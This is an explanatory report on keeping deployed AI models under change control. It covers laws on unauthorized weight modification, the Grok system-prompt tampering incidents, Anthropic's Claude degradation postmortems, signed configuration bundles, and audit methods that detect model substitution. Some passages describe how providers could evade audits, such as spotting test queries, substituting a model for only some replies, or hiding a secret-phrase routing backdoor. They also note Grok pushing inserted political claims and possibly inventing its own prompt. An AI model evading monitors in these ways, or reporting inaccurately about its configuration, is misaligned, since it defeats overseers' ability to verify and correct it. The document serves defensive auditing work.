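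Newer documents respond to laws that explicitly mention modification. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its framework for California's law covers the protection of weights and the risk of sabotage by AI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the framework that California requires and a public summary for the EU code. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the security measures include encryption of weights, multi-factor authentication and multi-party approval. Multi-party approval could stop a lone insider from replacing a model if it applies to writing weights as well as reading or copying them.

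NVIDIA says it signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalog using the OpenSSF format, so customers can check whether a model has changed since NVIDIA signed it. The signature doesn't show who could have changed the model before then. To judge that, a customer would need to know how many people can overwrite a model awaiting release, whether anyone else has to approve the change, and who keeps the record of changes.

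### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law probably wouldn't cover the bank, which only adapted an existing model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each covered company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording includes employees, but the law leaves the choice of controls to the company.

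The law doesn't define "unreleased". The term most naturally covers the weights of a model that customers use online but can't download, which are the weights an insider would alter to affect the public. A company may redact its published framework to protect its security, so a control may exist even if the published version doesn't mention it.

The duty to report incidents is much narrower. An unauthorized modification of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee alters a popular model to steer customers into bad investments and they lose $200 million, the company doesn't have to report the change as a critical safety incident, because nobody is physically hurt and the loss is below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. The company also doesn't have to report an altered model that it catches before release.

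The company has 15 days to submit a required report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that the state's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

The governor signed an amendment to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) follows California's wording on unauthorized modification and uses the same narrow definition of an incident. But it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

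The original New York law would have covered more near misses. According to Mondaq, a critical failure of the controls on who can modify a model could have been a reportable incident if the failure suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The amendment removed that provision, so a company that discovers that anyone on its staff could have modified a model may now have nothing to report if nobody was hurt.

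The EU code is optional to sign, but it is more detailed than either state law. Its main security commitment mentions unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft but not modification, which is addressed in more specific measures, such as background checks for people with write access and checks for tampered training data. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, if it justifies the choice. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download.

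The code also requires something close to a change record. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model and update it when a change, such as further training, materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Each update includes a log of its date, version number and reason. The reports only cover changes the company knows about, so the company still needs hashes and access logs to find the others.

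NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to develop more specific guidance, whose scope includes model weights and configuration settings. An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST plans five overlays, including one for developers, but as of that month the project page listed only a concept paper and a discussion outline for predictive AI. In the meantime, an auditor of the bank's assistant can use CM-5 from the existing catalog to examine who can replace the weights, and SI-7 to examine how the bank would detect a replacement.

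## How are system prompts and other serving settings kept under change control?

Even if nobody can replace the assistant's weights, someone can change its answers by editing the serving configuration, which is everything other than the weights that shapes a deployed model's output. These edits don't change the hash of the weights.

One example is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to waive a fee. For the first word of the reply, the model gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of 1. The software divides each score by the temperature, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the resulting power, and converts the two results into probabilities:

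| Temperature | Chance of "no" | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely words. The software keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a threshold. At a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.7, "no" reaches the threshold alone, so the assistant always refuses. At a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps both words, so more than a quarter of customers get a "yes".

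Rewriting the system prompt can change answers on many subjects at once. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, under system prompts xAI had written at different times. By July 11, 2025, the prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A version for businesses, which runs without those instructions, gave more neutral answers.

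### What belongs in the inventory

In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. In a comment quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that the temperature setting hadn't changed. To give such an assurance, a company needs a list of everything that can affect an answer.

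| Setting | What a change could do at the bank |
|---|---|
| System prompt, including any text that software adds to it | Tell the assistant to waive fees more readily |
| Model routing | Send some customers to a different model or group of servers |
| Sampling values, such as temperature and top-p | Make refusals more or less consistent |
| Safety-filter thresholds | Let through a request that scores 0.9 for suspected fraud, if the limit rises from 0.8 to 0.95 |
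| Tools and search | Let the assistant issue refunds, or draw on different sources |
| Reasoning effort and conversation memory | Make the assistant think for less time or forget earlier messages |
| Inference software, which runs the model | Alter the calculated probabilities through a new compiler or number format |
| Hardware | Produce slightly different results on another type of chip |
| Feature switches | Turn any of these changes on for some or all customers |

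These settings are often stored in different places. The prompt may be in a code repository, the filter threshold in a web dashboard, and the routing rules in a network device. So the inventory should list where each setting is stored, who can edit it, and which log records edits to it.

Feature switches are easy to leave out of change control because flipping one doesn't require a release. In July 2026, researchers reported that xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploaded users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test it sent 5.10 GiB for a task that needed 192 KB. xAI stopped the uploads with a server-side switch and could in theory resume them without releasing a new version, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). Comparing hashes of the program from before and after the switch was flipped would not have revealed the change.

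### Two unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, xAI allowed users to read Grok's system prompt, and users of the social network X noticed a new line in it. The line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that the system was working as it should (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

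The change was exposed because users could read the prompt. But one employee had been able to alter the instructions behind Grok's public answers, and xAI relied on people outside the company to notice.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. It kept returning to the subject after users objected, even in conversations about cartoons or landscapes, The Decoder reported. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, said that someone had modified the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. and bypassed the company's code review. The statement gave the time in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time, so an investigator would have to check the hour. xAI had reversed the change by the time it made the statement the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for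 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

| Incident | What xAI stated | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| February | An employee acted without confirmation, and Musk wasn't involved | The new line in the prompt |
| May | Someone circumvented code review and told Grok to give a specific political response | Grok's replies about South Africa |

xAI didn't name the person behind the May incident, publish the altered wording, or explain how the change got past review. Grok posted that a "rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, but xAI's statement doesn't use that phrase. A chatbot's description of its own configuration is weak evidence, because the chatbot may have taken it from its real instructions, found it online, or made it up.

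xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. This addresses the cause most directly, but xAI already had a review process and didn't explain how the new checks would differ. They would work only if no route to the live prompt avoided them. xAI also promised a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

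### What does a published prompt prove?

xAI's other remedy was to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change. A published prompt shows what the company says it is running. If an employee edits the live prompt directly, the published copy stays as it was, so publication alone might not have exposed the May change.

Within two months of the promise, on July 8, 2025, Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code at about 11 p.m. the night before had unexpectedly added outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed several lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

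Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. If xAI's explanation is correct, the public copy didn't match the prompt in production. Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically with each deployment. xAI may have approved the code update, but it apparently hadn't approved the resulting prompt, so the prompt was also an unauthorized change.

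The repository did receive some later corrections. Willison (2025) documented that in mid-July xAI published instructions telling Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own identity or preferences. xAI also updated the published prompt after Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, according to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*.

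By the end of May 2026, however, the repository had not changed for about six months, according to SourcePulse's tracking page, *grok-prompts*. An outsider can't tell from this whether xAI kept the same prompts or stopped publishing new ones. The files are also templates that software fills in before the model receives them, so even a current copy may not contain the whole prompt.

Asking the chatbot for its system prompt isn't a reliable way to find out what the prompt says. When one user seemed to get a prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

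Most companies publish less than xAI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their most advanced models. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not the API that other companies use, and they omit some tool descriptions. The EU code requires signatories to include the system prompt in the model report they give the AI Office. The AI Office then has a dated copy to compare with later evidence, although the company supplies that copy.

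### An approved prompt can change the answers too

Shortly before the "MechaHitler" episode, xAI deliberately changed Grok's prompt. Accounts date the change to July 6 or 7. The new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Users soon complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

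In the Times test, the wording of the prompt changed Grok's answer about political violence. Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Musk had complained in June about Grok's answer on the subject and promised to fix it.

xAI published the new wording and gave no indication that anyone had bypassed review. The July change therefore appears to have been authorized, unlike the one in May, although both altered Grok's political answers. Change control can show that the people in charge chose a prompt, but not that they chose well. Someone who objects to the July wording needs a rule about what the prompt may contain, because a stricter approval process would still have approved it.

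### How Claude got worse without new weights

Serving changes can also degrade a model's answers by accident. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes overlapping faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. After one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong.

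The second came from an incorrect setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third bug began because some steps in choosing a word used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit. The steps could give different results for which word was most likely, and that word was sometimes dropped from the choices. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August, engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most likely words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

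Comparing the live settings with the approved ones could have helped with the first two faults. It would have been less useful for the compiler bug, because the servers were running code that Anthropic had deliberately deployed.

Anthropic normally tries changes on small "canary" groups first, but its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. When complaints rose on August 29, the company had no clear way to link them to recent changes and didn't immediately suspect the traffic change. Detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs, according to *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public incident log.

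The small share of affected requests also made the routing error hard to catch. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers at random, 100 independent test requests have a 45% chance of missing those servers. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 373 requests, and a request that reaches the wrong server may still get a good answer. Because routing was sticky, a tester would also have to start a new conversation for each request.

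Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. A unit test could reveal the error before it affected a whole answer by comparing the fast method's results with those of the slower, exact method.

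### Three approved changes in spring 2026

Better tests didn't prevent another decline the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent and related products to three deliberate changes:

| Introduced | Change | Problem | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | Users found the agent less intelligent | April 7 |
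| March 26 | Clear old reasoning when a user returns after an hour | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful | April 10 |
| April 16 | Tell the agent to write shorter messages | A broader test showed a 3% drop in performance | April 20 |

The March 26 change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic had tested the April prompt internally for several weeks without finding a problem. An approval record for either change would have been genuine, but the approvers didn't know what the change would do.

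Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to measure their effects. It built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the agent less capable.

### Putting every setting in one signed bundle

The bank can make these problems easier to trace by treating the whole serving configuration as one release. It lists the approved value of every setting in a small file, then signs the file:

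| Item | Approved value in bundle 31 |
|---|---|
| Weights | 07ae, with add-on b952 for mortgage questions |
| System prompt | Template whose hash begins e604 |
| Text the software may insert | Date and customer's first name |
| Temperature and top-p | 0.5 and 0.99 |
| Fraud-filter limit | 0.8 |
| Tools | Look up a balance; waive a fee of up to $25 |
| Routing | Mortgage questions use the add-on; others don't |
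| Inference software | Container image whose hash begins 2bd7 |
| Hardware | Two tested types of chip |
| Feature switches | The approved position of each switch |

The hash of this list becomes the bundle's identifier, here 5ce9, just as the root hash identifies the model's files. The control then works as follows:

1. *Approve the combination.* A colleague reviews the difference between the old and new bundles. The bank tests the new bundle as a whole, as it does with a model and its adapters.
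2. *Deploy only signed bundles.* Each server checks the signature and takes its settings from the bundle. If it also accepts a prompt from a separate database, anyone who can edit the database can bypass the control.
3. *Log the identifier with every response.* The log also records the server, the type of chip and a hash of the prompt the model actually received.
4. *Compare live servers with the bundle.* The bank reads the settings from the running software every few minutes, as it does when checking for configuration drift.
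5. *Run fixed test prompts.* The prompts take the same route as customers' questions and cover every group of servers and type of chip.

The date and the customer's name make every final prompt different, so the software can replace those two fields with blanks before computing the hash in step 3. It must not blank out anything else. If a code update added old instructions, as xAI says happened in July 2025, the hash of the final prompt would no longer match, even though the template's hash still would.

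The logged identifier also helps engineers trace the source of complaints. If 120 of the day's 200 complaints come from a group of servers that handles 5% of the traffic, engineers can check those servers first, without reading any customer's conversation. Grouping complaints this way could have made Anthropic's routing error easier to find.

A bank of fixed test prompts catches faults that comparing settings misses, such as the compiler bug. Answers vary somewhat even when nothing has changed, so the bank should score each answer for correctness rather than check for identical wording. It also needs enough prompts to distinguish a small decline from ordinary variation. If the assistant normally passes 90% of 200 tests, a drop of three percentage points means only six more failures, which could easily happen by chance.

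Changing the system prompt doesn't require copying 35 GB of weights again, because the bundle lists only the hashes of large files. A team might still object to losing the main convenience of a system prompt, the ability to change it in seconds. For emergencies, the bank can prepare a stricter bundle in advance, with the fee-waiver tool switched off, and let the engineer on duty activate it.

An administrator with full control of a server could still make it report identifier 5ce9 while using a different prompt. The bank can collect the test results and store the logs outside that administrator's control, and hardware attestation can provide further evidence. An auditor can test the alerts by making a harmless edit, as with file monitoring.

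### When two versions are supposed to be running

A staged rollout gives a new version to a few customers before the rest. If the bank gives bundle 32 to 5% of customers and keeps bundle 31 for the others, a difference between two servers no longer shows that something is wrong. The baseline has to include both bundle identifiers, the servers that may run each bundle, and the share of traffic each bundle should receive.

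That share needs approval too. In August 2025, a routine traffic change at Anthropic turned a small fault into a large one without altering the model. At the bank, about 1,000 of 20,000 responses should carry the identifier for bundle 32. If 1,600 do, the difference is far too large to be chance, and someone should check who changed the routing.

Experiments multiply the number of versions. If the bank can turn six features on or off independently, it can run 64 combinations and may have tested only a few. In spring 2026, two unrelated experiments made the Claude Code memory bug harder for Anthropic to reproduce. One was a server-side experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since decided to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

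The bank can limit the combinations by allowing only a few experiments at once and giving each permitted combination its own bundle. A register of experiments should list the owner, the approved settings, the customers included and the end date. Without a register, an engineer can give a friend's account a more generous fee-waiver prompt and call it a test. The monitor can use the register to flag any response whose identifier doesn't belong to an approved experiment, and any experiment that runs past its end date.

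## Can an outsider tell whether a served AI model has been changed?

The bank can compare its assistant with a signed bundle because it controls the servers. A customer, a regulator or an outside auditor may only be able to send the assistant questions and read its answers. The bank is in the same position when it rents a model from another company. Outsiders usually can't control how a provider samples answers or see the provider's internal logs, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out.

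Outsiders can look for changes by comparing the served model with a reference. If the developer has published the weights, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the served model's. If the weights are secret, the auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, but a change by the developer may affect both. To detect such a change, the auditor needs answers that someone saved before it was made.

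### How many answers does it take?

Suppose the approved assistant refuses a certain fee request 70% of the time, and a changed version refuses it 60% of the time. With 20 answers from each, the auditor would expect 14 refusals and 12, a gap that chance often produces by itself. If the two refusal rates are *p* and *q*, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly

7.85 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)^2

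The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 answers from each version.

Small changes take many answers to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The auditor needs about 1,370 answers from each version if the changed one refuses 65% of the time, but only 21 from each if it refuses 30% of the time. The auditor therefore wants prompts that the two versions answer very differently, but rarely knows in advance which ones will. Asking many prompts a few times each makes it more likely that some will show a large gap. The auditor then has to combine the results into one test, because 20 separate tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

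An outsider also needs fewer queries when each reply provides more information. A full reply contains more information than a yes or no, and some services report the probability the model gave to each word. If the probability of "no" is 70% in one version and 60% in the other, a single reply from each is enough to show the difference, apart from small numerical variations.

### Eleven of 31 Llama services

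*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used full replies to check whether companies that rented out Meta's open Llama models were serving the published weights. The test gives the same prompts to the rented model and to a trusted copy, then compares the replies position by position. For example, "The fee is waived" and "The fee is due" match in three of four words. If replies from the same source match each other more closely than they match replies from the other source, the two sources probably differ. To measure how large a difference chance alone can produce, the researchers repeated the comparison with two sets of replies from the trusted copy.

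In trials, the test used 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts, with an average of ten replies to each. Its median power was 77.4% against model copies that were compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text). It also detected brief extra training on code more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, where an endpoint is one company's service for one model. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's weights, even though the researchers accepted a match at either of two levels of numerical precision. Each audit cost less than $1. Replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Only two providers disclosed at the time that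 they used techniques that alter a model's output. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the paper states that no provider saw the work before publication.

### Catching a cheaper substitute

Later research often concerns providers that charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three popular resellers that offer models in regions where the developers don't sell them. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", its characteristic pattern of responses, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%.

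An auditor can now fingerprint a model with only 250 queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colors. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so one might pick 7 far more often than another does. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each, compares the counts with stored counts from a trusted service, and combines the five comparisons into one verdict.

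Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with each model passed off as each of the others. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But the service was honest in only one case in 16, so the figure could stay above 99.5% even if the test wrongly flagged 5% of honest services.

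A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the substitute model for only some replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when a compressed copy of the model supplied 20% of the replies, the 2024 test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the weights to calculate how improbable each reply is. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift the probabilities of all the replies together, so the test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still extremely improbable at that temperature.

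With 200 requests, the test had at least 69% power to detect 10% substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints, and an audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. The test was worse at detecting the previous release of the same model, as served by its developer. When that release supplied 10% of the replies, the test's power was 42% for short replies but close to zero for long ones. Its power for long replies never exceeded 7%, even when the older release supplied a quarter of them.

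### Watching one service over time

A regulator that approved a model in March may only want to know whether the same model is still running in September. Checking every hour requires a cheap test with very few false alarms, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 of them a year.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token, which is a word or part of a word. The method records the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens and compares their averages across requests, because the values vary slightly from one request to the next. On models with small, known alterations, it achieved an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so random guessing would achieve 0.5.

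Hourly monitoring with this method would cost $0.14 a year at the prices the study used, compared with $146 for the 2024 test, which scored 0.670. The study tracked 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. But only 23% of the endpoints it could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts on which two candidates for the reply's first word are almost exactly tied. Suppose "no" and "yes" both score 2.00, and a tiny change to the weights raises "no" to 2.01. At a temperature of 1, the chance of "no" rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting that would take about 628,000 answers from each version of the model. At a temperature of 0.001, the chance rises from 50%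 to 99.995%, so a few answers are enough.

The method sends each of five such prompts three times. A model with an exact tie gives three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, but does so on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. In trials, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the closest text-only alternative reached 0.88 at $67 a year. In 23 days of monitoring live services, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints.

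### Replaying the provider's calculation

Random numbers help determine which token a model writes next. If the provider reveals the seed, the starting value for those random numbers, an auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can replay the choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, called inference verification, in which the auditor feeds the prompt and the reply through the trusted copy and checks whether each token is the one the copy would have chosen.

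When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched. The method detected a copy compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler compression of the model's working memory. If a provider won't share its random seeds, the auditor can request answers at a temperature of zero, which involves no random numbers.

The auditor can't require a perfect match, because rounding differences can change a word even when the weights are identical. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, running one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero produced 80 different replies. Two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a way to remove this variation, according to *LLM-42* (2026). An auditor with the same hardware and software could then require identical results, but providers often use different chips.

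Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. But one system took 2,646 seconds per token for a small Llama model, and at that rate proving a 300-token reply would take about nine days.

### Why a difference may not be an unauthorized change

Several of these tests raise alarms when a provider changes a setting but keeps the model. Miao and colleagues found that minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter reply limit, caused frequent alarms for some models. Mei and colleagues' test flagged one developer's own service in 26.9% of audits until the researchers counted certain common settings as normal.

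Other tests try to ignore such changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time, a change in reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a small change in temperature 8% of the time. The low rate for temperature suits a customer who wants to know whether a reseller swapped the model, but it is a problem for a regulator who approved the bank's bundle, because an unapproved change in temperature is an unauthorized change.

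Even a correct alarm doesn't show who made a change or whether anyone approved it. One of the eight changes in the 2026 monitoring study matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different one. An outsider with only the model's answers couldn't have distinguished this announced change from sabotage. During the earlier study, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two declined to give details and two never replied. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model's fingerprint as evidence of substitution, but not proof of which model ran or what the operator intended.

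A provider can also recognize a test and send it to the approved model. Someone who asks for a random color 50 times, or sends the letter "x" every hour, is easy to spot. Mei and colleagues' test can use ordinary questions, which are harder to identify when each is asked once and they are spread over several accounts. A provider can also make testing more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there, whether or not that was the purpose.

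Rare behavior is the hardest to find. For example, the bank's assistant might waive every fee when a message contains a secret phrase. If an engineer trains this behavior into the weights, other answers might also change slightly, as they did after the extra training on code in the 2024 trials, and a sensitive test might detect the change. The engineer could instead add a routing rule that sends messages containing the phrase to another model. Every other message would still reach the approved model, so no number of ordinary test questions would reveal the rule.

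### How Apple's devices check a server

Attestation gives an outsider direct evidence about a server's software, so the outsider doesn't have to infer it from the answers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed it so that a device checks each server before sending it any data:

1. *Publish the software.* In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promises to release the software image of every production build and to list these releases in a tamper-evident public log.
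2. *Measure it.* When a server starts, its security chip, the Secure Enclave, verifies the software as it loads. A hash of the software is called its measurement.
3. *Sign a report.* The chip attests to the server's software and configuration, using keys that it generates and protects. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, reproduces this description from Apple's security guide.
4. *Check the report.* The user's device verifies the signature and looks for the reported software in the public log. It sends data only if it finds a match.

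Suppose the log lists a build whose hash begins 9d20. An Apple engineer adds a line that copies users' requests to another machine, and the hash now begins 41ee. Devices will not send data to a server running the altered build, because that build is not in the log. If Apple adds it to the log, devices will send data to the server, but outside researchers can then examine the build and find the extra line.

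According to *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025), Private Cloud Compute also uses anonymous authorization. A device can show that it is allowed to use the service without revealing whose device it is, which should make it harder to give a known auditor special treatment.

### Attestation for a rented model

A company that rents out models can use the same idea with general-purpose chips. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or alter. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in such an environment on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. This was a laboratory test of a small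 model, but it suggests that speed isn't the main obstacle. Providers have to offer attestation, and outsiders need to know which measurements to expect.

For the bank's assistant, the chip's signed report would have to cover the whole signed bundle. If the chip measures only the serving program, the report will look the same whatever weights or system prompt the program loads. The measured program therefore has to check the bundle's hash before it answers requests. The customer's software should also send a new random number for the chip to include in each report. Otherwise a server could reuse an old report after its software had been changed.

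Attestation can work even if the weights are secret. A regulator could test the assistant in March and record the bundle's hash, 5ce9. In September, a report containing the same hash would show that the bank was running the bundle the regulator had tested, without giving the regulator a copy of the weights.

The customer no longer has to rely on the honesty of the server's administrators, but still has to trust several other things:

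- The chip's maker designed it properly and protects the keys that identify genuine chips. On an H100 server, this includes NVIDIA and the maker of the main processor. Apple designs both its servers' chips and the devices that check them.
- The firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, works correctly.
- The measured software has no flaw that lets an intruder take it over while it is running. The measurement from startup would stay the same.
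- The customer's own software really performs the check and refuses to connect if it fails.
- The log shows everyone the same list.
- Nobody with physical access to the server has extracted its keys.

### Queries, attestation and on-site access

| Question | Queries | Attestation | On-site access to logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model's typical behavior changed? | Yes, with a known error rate, for the kinds of prompt tested | Only indirectly, by showing whether the software changed | Only if the provider kept answers or test results |
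| Is the approved version running now? | Can cast doubt on it but can't prove it | Yes, for everything the chip measured | Yes, if the auditor also hashes the live files |
| What was running last month? | Only if someone saved answers then | Only if someone saved the signed reports | Yes, if the logs are complete and nobody could edit them |
| Who made a change, and who approved it? | No | No | Usually, if the approval records are reliable |
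| What must the provider do? | Nothing beyond answering | Build the system in advance | Admit the auditor and hand over the records |

Whether an auditor would find the routing rule behind the secret fee-waiver phrase depends on the type of access they have. An auditor who can only send queries would almost certainly miss it. Attestation would expose it if the chip measured the routing software and the approved version didn't contain the rule. But if the rule sits on a separate machine that decides where each message goes, every attested server could send a valid report without revealing it. An auditor inside the bank could compare that machine's settings with the approved ones, find the account that added the rule, and ask to see the approval. The auditor has to know the machine exists, so the first document to request is the inventory of everything a customer's message passes through.
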